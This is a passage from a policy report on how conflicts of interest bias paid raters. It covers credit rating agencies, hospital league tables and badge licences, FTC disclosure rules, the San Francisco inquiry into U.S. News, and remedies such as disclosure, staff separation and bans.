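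If the agency gives a good rating after seeing a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. Good and bad investments are equally common in the model, so the probability of being caught is e × p. The agency inflates the rating if the fee is larger than e × p times the future profit it would lose.

The fee in this model is conditional, much like the fee for a badge licence. This was realistic for the complex securities the model covers. The SEC found in 2008 that the issuer typically paid only if the agency issued the rating, and a president of Moody's acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

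Inflating ratings is profitable in the model because some investors take them at face value. These investors might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. Agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency often serves the market better than two. Making issuers pay up front, whatever the result, would remove the agency's reason to inflate ratings. Issuers could still shop for ratings, however, because they could hide a rating they had paid for.

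Shopping biases ratings more when raters disagree more. In the earlier example of three honest raters, the bias was about 0.85 of a notch. If their typical error were two notches instead of one, as it might be for a new and complicated security, the bias would double to 1.7 notches.

Secrecy can also bias the ratings that investors see. In the model in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015), issuers disclose every rating that the market knows about, and can hide one only if investors are unsure whether it exists. Investors allow for this bias when they price a bond, but the ratings are still less informative, which leads investors to make worse investments.

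### When reputation deters inflation

Agencies answer that they would be foolish to risk their reputation for one fee. Whether that is true depends on three quantities. Inflating a rating pays if

immediate gain > chance of detection × future profit lost

Suppose an agency can gain $1 million by inflating a rating but would lose $8 million of future profit if investors found out. Inflating the rating is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 12.5 per cent. The expected loss is $0.8 million at a 10 per cent chance of detection and $1.6 million at 20 per cent, when the agency does better by being honest.

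An agency that is honest at 20 per cent may stop being so if conditions change.

| Conditions | Chance of detection | Future profit lost, in today's money ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Does inflating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 | No |
| A boom halves the number of defaults | 10% | 8.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Detection takes ten years (8% interest) | 20% | 3.7 | 0.74 | Yes |
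| A new competitor halves future profits | 20% | 4.0 | 0.8 | Yes |

The delay is realistic because agencies rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. The staff who approved a rating may have left by the time it proves wrong.

The formula also assumes that investors will punish the agency. If the law requires them to hold bonds with good ratings from designated agencies, even a discredited agency may keep most of its customers. Bolton and colleagues note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after a scandal, and that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies after 2008.

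Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, argue that reputation restrains an agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. An agency with a large business in ordinary bonds has a lot to lose from a scandal over mortgage securities. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency in their model is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors trust an agency with an excellent reputation, so issuers will pay for its top rating whether or not the security deserves it. A good reputation is therefore weaker evidence of current honesty than the agencies suggest.

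A larger penalty can make raters too harsh if it applies only to ratings that prove too high. In 2022 India's securities regulator suspended an agency called Brickwork Ratings over poor procedures and other failings. Mahapatro (2024), in *Regulating the Credit Ratings Market*, compared industries where Brickwork had been a large competitor with industries where it had been a small one. Where it had been large, ratings dropped by a notch for about one firm in five. The agencies missed 16 per cent fewer defaults, but false warnings rose by 168 per cent from a base of about 2 per cent. A false warning was a downgrade below investment grade with no default within a year. Mahapatro attributes the change to fear of the regulator rather than the loss of a competitor.

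### What happened when S&P began to charge

Between 1970 and 1974, issuers paid Moody's for ratings while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared after S&P started charging them too.

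S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a whole category. The rise lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ten basis points a year is more than twice the highest one-off fee S&P quoted in 2008, so issuers probably care much more about the rating than about the fee.

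Comparing the same bonds rules out the explanation that borrowers became safer, since Moody's ratings would have reflected that too. The gap could in principle have closed because Moody's became stricter, but S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as a conflict of interest would produce.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a different interpretation. An issuer has a contract and a working relationship with the agency it pays, and may share private information with it. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. After the switch to issuer payment, these agencies also predicted defaults more accurately and promptly than investor-paid agencies did.

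These findings weaken the case that the increase was pure favouritism, but they don't rule it out. Private information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, unless companies mostly share good news or investor-paid agencies had been too cautious about what they couldn't see. It is also unclear why private information would raise ratings only for the issuers with the most at stake.

Ratings could have become both more generous and more informative. If an agency gets better at telling strong firms from weak ones and also rates them all a fraction of a notch higher, an investor choosing between two bonds is better off. But a regulator who lets insurers buy any bond rated BBB− or higher is worse off, because some bonds that used to fall below that threshold now qualify.

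### Competition from Fitch

Regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch, a minor agency until the 1990s, issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used those differences to test how competition affected ratings from Moody's and S&P.

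An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share (one standard deviation) was associated with an average rise of 0.19 of a notch in firms' ratings, equivalent to one notch for about one firm in five. The estimate falls to one firm in nine after adjusting for fixed differences between firms and for their accounts, and to about one in 17 for ratings of individual bonds. The effect was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which have more reason to want a good rating.

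S&P's ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. Becker and Milbourn estimated how many times more likely firms rated below investment grade were to default within three years than investment-grade firms.

| Fitch's market share | How many times more likely |
|---|---|
| Low (about 13%) | 7.7 |
| Median | 4.7 |
| High (about 31%) | 2.2 |

These ratios are imprecise because they come from fewer than 200 defaults, only about a fifth of them by firms with investment-grade ratings. A comparison of two common ratings, B+ and BBB, gave a smaller drop, from 2.4 to 1.5. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether the drop occurred because Fitch had grown in industries where defaults are hard to predict. Company accounts predicted defaults as well there as elsewhere, so that was probably not the reason.

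Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds issued publicly in the United States. An issuer that dislikes S&P's opinion and refuses to pay gets an unsolicited rating anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition worked through reputation, with Fitch's arrival reducing the profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from staying honest (see the last row of the table of conditions above).

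Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result makes it doubtful that competition raised ratings, but it does not directly address Becker and Milbourn's more worrying finding, the drop in predictive power. On balance, there is little reason to expect another issuer-paid agency to improve ratings, and some reason to fear it would make them worse.

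### Structured debt before 2008

Structured debt is made by pooling loans, such as mortgages, and dividing the right to repayment into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get their money first, so it can be rated AAA even if many of the loans are risky. Many AAA tranches collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, a kind of structured debt, that one leading agency had rated. The agency used a model to calculate how large the AAA tranche could be, then often adjusted the result, usually upwards. Securities with large adjustments later suffered worse downgrades than the rest. They should have held up equally well if the analysts had been correcting for strengths that the model missed. Like the comparison of default rates for consulting clients in India, this finding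 counts against the private-information defence. Either a wish to please issuers or overconfidence could explain it.

Other studies that Bolton and colleagues review suggest that issuers influenced ratings. He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies rated the securities of large issuers more favourably. Ashcraft and colleagues found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, as the model would predict. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities with an AAA rating rose over eight years, other things being equal.

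According to a summary in the Review of Finance, one study found that agencies downgraded structured debt more often than other bonds, even after adjusting for issue date, size, coupon and maturity. The researchers think the most likely cause is that issuers pay for their ratings. But companies also pay for ratings of ordinary bonds, and those ratings proved much more reliable. Issuer payment can't explain the difference unless something made it more dangerous for structured debt.

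Several features of the structured debt market probably made agencies more likely to give favourable ratings. White had credited the large number of bond issuers with keeping agencies honest for three decades, but in one SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business, so losing one would have noticeably reduced an agency's revenue. Agencies also lacked the public data to publish unsolicited ratings of structured debt, so an arranger could avoid a strict agency's rating by withholding information from it. The securities were new and hard to model, which would have left more room for both honest disagreement and favourable adjustments.

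The bias in ordinary corporate ratings seems to have been modest, at a fraction of a notch in most estimates. Raters paid by the organisations they rate will therefore not necessarily fail as badly as credit rating agencies did with structured debt.

### The case for issuer-pays

The best argument for the issuer-pays model is that everyone can see the ratings. Small investors get them free, and outsiders can compare them with defaults, as most of the studies above do. If only subscribers could read the ratings, researchers would have to buy them before auditing them.

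Issuers also give information to the agencies they pay. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a firm's non-public information only if the firm pays for the rating. Long relationships may help too, because analysts who have followed a company for ten years should understand it better than newcomers do. But Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships had better ratings but did not default less often than comparable firms. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to game the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency, and investors demanded a discount on their bonds. Over a long relationship, companies therefore seem to learn at least as much about how to get a good rating as analysts learn about the company.

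The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2020 that the issuer-pays model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It pointed out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed. This is a low standard because investors can lose money even when the ranking is correct, for example if AAA securities default ten times as often as investors expected and BBB securities default more often still.

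In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) model a rating agency when nobody outside it can see how hard its analysts work. In their model, ratings contain larger errors when the rated firm orders them than when investors do. But investors order ratings too often, including when the information is not worth its cost, so neither arrangement is always better.

### Conflicts when investors pay

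The investor-pays model has survived on a small scale. White counted three small American agencies that still used it in 2009. The best known is Egan-Jones, which began as a subscription service and now also rates private deals.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk, and investors learned more from its rating changes. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so some of the improvement may have other causes. Fitch competed for S&P's customers, which gave S&P a reason to please them, whereas Egan-Jones sold ratings to investors, who could compare them with S&P's and notice when S&P was slow or generous.

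Investors do not always want accurate ratings, though. An insurer must hold capital against its investments, but less against bonds with better ratings, so it would like to own high-yield bonds with good ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, and concluded that an investor-paid agency may cater to such investors. Egan-Jones may instead have been finding bonds that the market had underpriced, which subscribers would also pay for. Comparing later defaults would help distinguish these explanations.

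The SEC has twice taken action against Egan-Jones. In a 2013 settlement, it barred the agency for 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency. The SEC had found that Egan-Jones overstated its experience with such securities when it applied for registration, and that it let two analysts help rate issuers whose securities they owned. In 2022 the agency and its founder, Sean Egan, agreed to pay about $2 million in penalties. The SEC said that Egan had helped set a client's rating while also involved in selling to that client, and that the agency had rated a client that supplied at least a tenth of its revenue.

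Most of these failings could occur under any funding model. An analyst who owns a company's bonds has a conflict of interest regardless of who pays the agency. The cases are better evidence that a small agency needs proper controls than that the investor-pays model corrupts ratings.

### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that companies take directly from investment funds and similar lenders instead of issuing public bonds. Insurers own a growing amount of it and need ratings to work out how much capital to hold. Agencies often give these ratings only to the parties to the deal.

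Insurers' use of private ratings has risen tenfold since 2018, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026). The site is openly hostile to the industry, but its complaint that insurers shop for ratings is plausible. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported new research that concluded that ratings systematically understate risk in a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market.

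Egan-Jones has become an important agency in this market. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026), on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the agency issued more than 3,200 ratings for private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or two to three a week, and more if several analysts work on each one. Egan defends the business and compares his company to Tesla. The workload leaves little time for each rating, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, since some deals may be simple or similar to earlier ones.

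Private credit has most of the conditions that made structured debt dangerous. Outsiders can't publish unsolicited ratings of a loan whose terms they have never seen, and they can't easily check a private rating against later defaults. The insurer that relies on the rating may want it to be high as much as the borrower does. If both prefer an inflated rating, changing who pays would not help much.

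### What carries over to league tables

Hospitals and universities usually do not ask to be graded or ranked, and the raters earn their money from sources other than fees for the rating itself. These ratings are only partly comparable to credit ratings.

| | Ordinary US corporate bonds | Structured debt before 2008 | Unsolicited league tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rated organisation prevent a bad rating? | Rarely | Often, by using another agency | Only if the rater needs its data |
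| Does the rater's income depend on a good rating? | Indirectly, through repeat business | Often directly | Directly, for badge licences |
| How many payers are there? | Thousands | About a dozen large ones | Often hundreds |
| What exposes a wrong rating? | Defaults and bond prices | Defaults, mostly in a slump | Seldom any single event |

The reputation condition applies to any rater, but the chance of detecting a bad rating varies greatly between fields. When a bond rated AAA defaults, it is clear that something went wrong. A death in a hospital graded A is weak evidence against the grade, because patients die in excellent hospitals too. Researchers can sometimes compare grades with death or infection rates across hundreds of hospitals, but these comparisons are noisy and test the whole scheme better than any single grade. A safety grade for an AI developer is harder still to check, since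 a careless developer may go years without a serious accident.

The invented rater earned $3.6 million a year from badge licences. If a scandal would cost it one year of that income, a chance of detection of just over one in a thousand is enough to deter it from giving one hospital an undeserved A, which brings in an expected $4,000. A suspicious rival with a copy of the formula could easily provide that chance. Lowering the threshold so that 35 per cent of hospitals get an A instead of 30 brings in $180,000 a year, even after allowing for the award's lower value, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 5 per cent to deter it. The chance is probably much lower, because nobody can say how many As there should be. With bonds, by contrast, defaults eventually expose an agency whose ratings have become too generous overall.

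Hospitals also shop for ratings at a different stage, after publication, when they choose which award to advertise. Someone who sees only the billboard gets the same upward bias as an investor who sees only the best of three ratings, but can avoid it by looking up all three grades, which investors in structured debt could not do.

Few patients look, however. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, investors know when a rating must exist, so they can tell when an issuer is hiding one. A patient who knew that Leapfrog grades most hospitals could likewise guess why a hospital advertises only its Healthgrades award, but most patients probably behave more like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model.

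A new rater that also earns its income from badge licences mainly gives hospitals another award to choose from, and it will have the same incentive as the others to grade generously. If the results on S&P and Egan-Jones also apply to hospital ratings, a rater with different funders would be more useful, provided that readers or journalists compare its grades with the others. Readers are unlikely to pay for it, so the money would have to come from employers, insurers, foundations or governments, which might have their own preferences about the grades.

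## Disclosure rules, separation of staff and bans on side business

The mildest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it to readers. Stricter rules separate the people who sell a rater's services from the people who decide its ratings, and the strictest forbid the rater to sell some services. Disclosure is by far the most popular remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call it the one constant across very different policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure is cheap and does not require the rater to give up any income.

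### American disclosure rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, expects anyone who endorses a product to disclose a "material connection" with its seller, meaning one that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement (FTC, 2025). The endorser must disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The disclosure need not give full details, but it has to be clear enough for consumers to judge how much the connection matters.

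One of the FTC's examples is a website that ranks headphones. If manufacturers pay for higher places, the ranking is deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because the payments decide the order. If the site takes money from manufacturers in some other way, such as commission on sales, it may rank their products but must disclose the money clearly. A formula that ranks sellers higher because of their relationship with the site is also misleading. The Better Business Bureau used to give points to firms that paid dues, which looks very much like such a formula.

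It is less clear how the rule applies to badges. In another example, a paper company pays a nonprofit to evaluate its product, then prints the nonprofit's seal on its packaging. Neither has to disclose the fee, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. A hospital could argue the same about its badge, but it pays only after a good result, whereas the paper company paid for the evaluation. People who know that U.S. News ranks hospitals without being asked also have little reason to expect that a hospital paid anything.

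A ranking may not count as an endorsement. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a critic's film review is not an endorsement, but an excerpt becomes one when the producer puts it in an advertisement. By that logic, the rule would cover a badge on a hospital's billboard but perhaps not the ranking on the rater's own website. The headphone example, however, suggests that the rule would cover the ranking too. The guides are the FTC's non-binding interpretation of the law, so in a disputed case the FTC would still have to show that the rater had broken the underlying statute.

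LendEDU, a website that compares student loans and other financial products, called its rankings objective, but the FTC alleged that it "sold its rankings to the highest bidder". The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees, or their family, friends and associates, had written 90 per cent of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot. The company agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000. The final order, as the FTC describes it, forbids LendEDU from misrepresenting how objective its rankings are, how payments influence its content, or what connections it has with the companies it covers. LendEDU can still earn money from lenders under the order.

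### The San Francisco inquiry into U.S. News

On 20 June 2023 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, wrote to U.S. News about its hospital rankings. In the letter, *Concerns with U.S. News & World Report Hospital Rankings*, Chiu (2023) said that ranked hospitals paid the company for badge licences, subscriptions to the unpublished data behind the rankings, and advertising. He cited a Washington Post report that badges had brought in 15 per cent of U.S. News's total revenue in 2013. That figure would include badges for colleges and anything else it ranked, so the hospitals' share was probably smaller. Chiu argued that the FTC's rule required U.S. News to disclose the payments, and he asked for a list of the hospitals that had paid.

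Most of the letter was about the ranking method. Chiu asked, for example, why the children's hospital ranking gave 19 points for cystic fibrosis care and one for sickle cell care, when sickle cell disease mostly affects Black children. He also asked about Doximity, a network for doctors. U.S. News appeared to own a stake in Doximity and to send its opinion surveys only to doctors who used it, which would be a conflict of interest separate from hospitals' payments.

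U.S. News replied in July that the letter infringed its freedom of expression. According to the company's account in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *U.S. News appeals federal judge's dismissal of lawsuit over subpoenas*, it then heard nothing for almost six months. On 9 January 2024 Chiu issued two subpoenas, one with 14 questions and the other with six requests for documents. The first six questions were about which hospitals had paid for badges, data, advertising, "Featured Hospital" placement or anything else, and how much. The next seven were about the method and the claims U.S. News made for it, and the last was about Doximity. Chiu also asked for the company's internal policies on taking money from hospitals.

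U.S. News sued Chiu in federal court on 23 January, the day before its answers to the subpoenas were due. It argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment and California's law protecting journalists. Judge William Orrick dismissed the suit on 7 May, ruling that the company had sued too early (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *U.S. News & World Report v. Chiu*, 2024). If U.S. News refused to answer, the city would have to ask a state court to enforce the subpoenas, and the company could make its free speech arguments there. Orrick also granted the city's motion under a California law against suits that aim to silence people, so U.S. News had to pay the city's legal costs for that motion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Federal court dismisses U.S. News and World Report's baseless lawsuit* (2024).

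Orrick ruled only on timing, so his order gives little guidance on whether a government can make a rater name the organisations that pay it. U.S. News appealed, but the two sides settled on 25 April 2025. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025) describes the terms. U.S. News had 30 days to put a notice on its Best Hospitals home page and ranking pages saying that it may earn revenue from some hospitals. The notice links to a page explaining how hospitals may pay. U.S. News also agreed to publish an opinion piece by Chiu criticising its method.

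SFist's *SF City Attorney David Chiu Prompts US News to Disclose* (2025) reported that U.S. News would disclose which hospitals pay. The city's own account doesn't mention a duty to name hospitals or disclose amounts.

The city therefore seems to have got much less than it asked for. Full answers to the first six questions would have let researchers compare the rankings of paying and non-paying hospitals. The notice at least appears on the same page as the rankings, unlike Leapfrog's footnote about assigned scores.

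A general notice that some hospitals pay the rater cannot help a patient choose between two hospitals, even if the patient knows exactly how large the bias is. Suppose half of all ranked hospitals pay, and paying adds four points to a hospital's score. Two hospitals both deserve 80 points, but one pays and scores 84. A patient who doesn't know which hospitals pay can only subtract the average bias of two points from every score, which leaves the paying hospital four points ahead. If the rater named the hospitals that pay, the patient could subtract four points from the paying hospital's score alone.

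### Experiments on whether disclosure helps

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a well-known experiment on disclosure. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the volunteer guessed too high. Volunteers who knew about this incentive still did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose it.

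Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. They may raise their figure because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel less obliged to hold back because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

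An invented example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. A jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the volunteer guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the volunteer, now more sceptical, guesses $24. The volunteer has taken $4 off the advice instead of $1, but the guess is $4 too high instead of $3.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment by Russo and Schoemaker in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses leaned towards that year. A ranking is much more relevant than a phone number, so it is probably even harder to ignore.

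Disclosure worked better in later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when the adviser's profession had a strong norm of putting clients first.

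Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers gave a figure outside it. In the original experiments the range was wide, so an adviser could exaggerate and still plausibly claim to be honest. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is not a neutral judge, but the objection is a good one, and Church and Kuang acknowledged a similar limitation in their own study. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and say it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

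When a rater with a published formula calculates a hospital's score, it is in a similar position to Koch and Schmidt's advisers, because a rival can work out the correct score. Deciding how many hospitals should get an A is more like the task in the original experiments, because nearly any number is defensible. If the findings apply to raters, disclosure will help most with individual scores, which the published formula already protects, and least with the design of the awards, where badge income is more likely to cause bias.

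Some of the harmful effects of disclosure should be weaker for raters than for doctors or financial advisers. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people can feel pressure to follow an adviser who has just admitted a conflict of interest, because ignoring the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure is weaker if they can ignore the advice privately, as anyone reading a website can. A rater can also exaggerate a single grade only so far, because no grade is higher than an A, although it can still give more hospitals an A.

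In medicine, disclosure changes what people think of research. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* cites earlier experiments in which people trusted researchers less, and thought less of their work, after learning that industry had funded it. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians read about a fictional antidepressant study. Those who also read about its conflicts of interest found it less credible by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ghostwriting probably accounted for part of the effect, because the description mentioned it along with the financial ties.

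The clinicians may have discounted the fictional study too much, since nothing in it suggested that the data were wrong, while the coin-jar volunteers discounted too little. Readers seem not to know how strongly to react to a disclosure, and honest and biased raters have to publish the same notice.

Disclosure is probably more useful to researchers than to patients. The studies of Indian credit ratings and of QS depended on public records of what individual clients had bought. A general notice that the rater "may earn revenue" from some of the organisations it rates would not have been enough for either study. A regulator or funder that wants useful disclosure should ask for names and amounts in a file that anyone can download.

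### Keeping sales staff away from ratings

A stronger measure is to separate the staff who decide ratings from the staff who handle fees and sales. Credit rating agencies have the most developed rules. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 17g-5 prohibits anyone who helps decide a rating from negotiating the fee for it or taking part in sales or marketing. The EU's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies has similar rules and also limits how long a lead analyst may cover the same company, normally to four years. The limit is sensible, given Mählmann's evidence that long relationships make ratings too favourable.

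Raters outside finance sometimes choose to partly separate their rating work from their commercial work. U.S. News told a court that it gives "no weight to financial considerations" and that it works with an independent research institute on its rankings. Leapfrog sells its licences through an outside agency. Both arrangements reduce the number of people who have a reason to favour a customer, but the rater still receives the licence income.

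Separating analysts from sales staff works best against favouritism in individual scores, because analysts can't favour paying organisations if they don't know which ones pay. It doesn't address coaching, and it does little to protect the design of the ratings if the executives who approve thresholds and categories see the sales figures.

The results from India and from the ESG takeovers suggest that putting the two businesses in separate companies under one owner is not enough either. A group's leaders gain from both businesses, and staff in one company may know who the important customers are.

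Small raters find it hard to separate rating from selling at all. The SEC penalised Egan-Jones for mixing the two, and the same could easily happen at any agency where one person is both the chief analyst and the best salesman. Someone assessing a small rater should ask who can overrule a score, who sees the list of customers, and whose pay depends on sales. If it is the same person in each case, a written policy on separation will make little difference.

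### Bans and caps

US rules on auditors' consulting work moved from disclosure towards a ban. Cain reports that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from audits, often from the same clients. The SEC responded with rules that relied heavily on disclosure, including disclosure of what each client paid its auditor and for which services. Enron collapsed the next year, after its auditor Arthur Andersen had failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

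Credit rating agencies face a narrower ban. Under Rule 17g-5, an agency may not rate a borrower after advising it on its corporate or legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities. The EU forbids much the same advice. These rules stop an agency from designing a security and then rating it. They are less effective against coaching, because a borrower can learn almost as much from a rating assessment, which contains no recommendations, as from advice.

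The SEC also bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10 per cent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The EU requires agencies to publish the names of rated clients that provide more than 5 per cent of their revenue. The hospital chain in the earlier invented example provided exactly 10 per cent of a rater's income, so under the American rule the rater would have to give up some of the chain's business or stop grading it. A rater that publishes a league table should give up the business rather than stop grading, because otherwise its biggest customer could escape a bad grade by spending more.

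A cap protects individual scores from a powerful customer. It hardly affects badge licences, because hundreds of hospitals each pay a small amount.

ESG ratings came under EU supervision more recently. Regulation 2024/3005, which applies from 2 July 2026, requires raters that operate in the EU to obtain authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority or qualify through another route. The legal entity that issues ESG ratings may not also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. This is stricter than requiring staff to work in separate offices, but a parent company can still own both businesses, as Moody's and S&P did after their takeovers.

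American hospitals can show that they meet the federal standards for Medicare payments by passing a private accreditor's inspections, but some accreditors or their affiliates also sell consulting to hospitals. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare proposed to limit this consulting, particularly in the run-up to an inspection. A time limit would restrict accreditors less than a complete ban, while stopping hospitals from buying help just before an inspection, when the temptation is greatest. But advice bought well before the inspection could still help a hospital pass, and the accreditor would still want to keep the client. The agency may since have made the proposal final, changed it or withdrawn it.

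A difference-in-differences study, with a second rater outside the rule as the benchmark, would give the best evidence on whether such rules change ratings. The EU's ESG regulation offers a good opportunity for one. Researchers could use the method that Li and colleagues applied to the takeovers to test whether clients' ratings fall again when a rater has to separate or drop its other businesses.

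The Indian results give some reason to prefer a ban on side business to separation of staff, but they do not show that a ban would remove the bias. Clients might buy the same coaching from the rater's former employees, although the rater would at least lose its own reason to favour them.

### Free speech, cost and lost income

Press organisations object to government inquiries into ratings. In a brief supporting U.S. News's appeal, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2024) and three other groups argued that a ranking and its method are editorial judgements, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. They said the First Amendment protects those judgements even if the publisher makes money from them, and that a government may not correct a private publisher's bias. They warned that the many other news organisations that publish product reviews could face similar investigations.

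The free speech objection is strong against the seven questions about method, because how many points to give for sickle cell care is a matter of opinion that a city attorney should not decide. It is much weaker against the questions about payments, because U.S. News could name every paying hospital without changing any rank. Chiu put both kinds of question in one subpoena, which made it easier for U.S. News to present the whole inquiry as an attack on its opinions. The order against Leapfrog, which prohibits certain ways of calculating a grade, is also far more vulnerable to the objection than a rule about naming payers would be.

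U.S. News told the court that enforcing the subpoenas might discourage hospitals from advertising with it or giving it data. That could well happen, and a rater that lost its data would publish worse rankings. Its argument also suggests U.S. News expected some hospitals to be uncomfortable with the public knowing what they paid.

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small rater's budget. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year would take about 2 per cent of an $8 million budget but 30 per cent of a $500,000 one. Costly rules could therefore leave readers with fewer raters, most of them large and commercial. The EU lightens some of its requirements for small credit and ESG raters, which is reasonable, although a small rater can depend more on a single customer than a large one does. Raters of any size can publish a list of their payers at very little cost.

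Bans also remove income that helps keep ratings free, and how much depends on what is banned. The invented rater with the $8 million budget would lose less than 2 per cent of its budget from a ban on consulting and 18 per cent from a ban on licences, after allowing for the costs saved. The evidence of bias is also stronger for consulting, so it is the obvious one to give up first. Real raters may have higher margins on consulting, so a funder should ask for the figures.

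Advising hospitals teaches a rater how hospitals work, and some raters will say they need consulting to understand the organisations they rate. But the default rates of consulting clients in India are evidence that this knowledge does not make ratings more accurate. A rater can also learn from hospitals without charging them, and it can publish its advice so that every hospital gets the same coaching.

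The table compares the safeguards, listed roughly from weakest to strongest, across the main kinds of income from rated organisations. None of the safeguards reduces a rater's dependence on those organisations for data or access.

| Safeguard | Badge licences | Consulting and data sales | Advertising | Fees for the rating itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General notice that some organisations pay | Warns readers, but leaves thresholds alone | Warns readers, but does not identify clients | Warns readers | Adds little where readers already know |
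| Names and amounts | Lets outsiders compare payers with non-payers | Same, and shows who could have had coaching | Lets outsiders compare advertisers with others | Reveals the largest customers |
| Sales staff kept away from ratings | Protects scores, and thresholds only if those who set them don't see sales | Reduces favouritism but not coaching | Reduces favouritism | Stops analysts from bargaining over fees |
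| Separate company under the same owner | Leaves the owner's interest in more winners | Did not prevent bias in India | Leaves the owner's interest | Leaves the owner's interest |
| Cap on income from one customer | Little effect, since each licence is small | Limits the power of big clients | Limits the power of big advertisers | Limits the power of big borrowers |
| Ban on the income | Removes the reason to add winners, at a high cost | Ends paid coaching by the rater, often at a low cost | Removes the conflict, at a cost that varies | Requires someone else to pay for the rating |

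## How raters of AI developers are funded and given access

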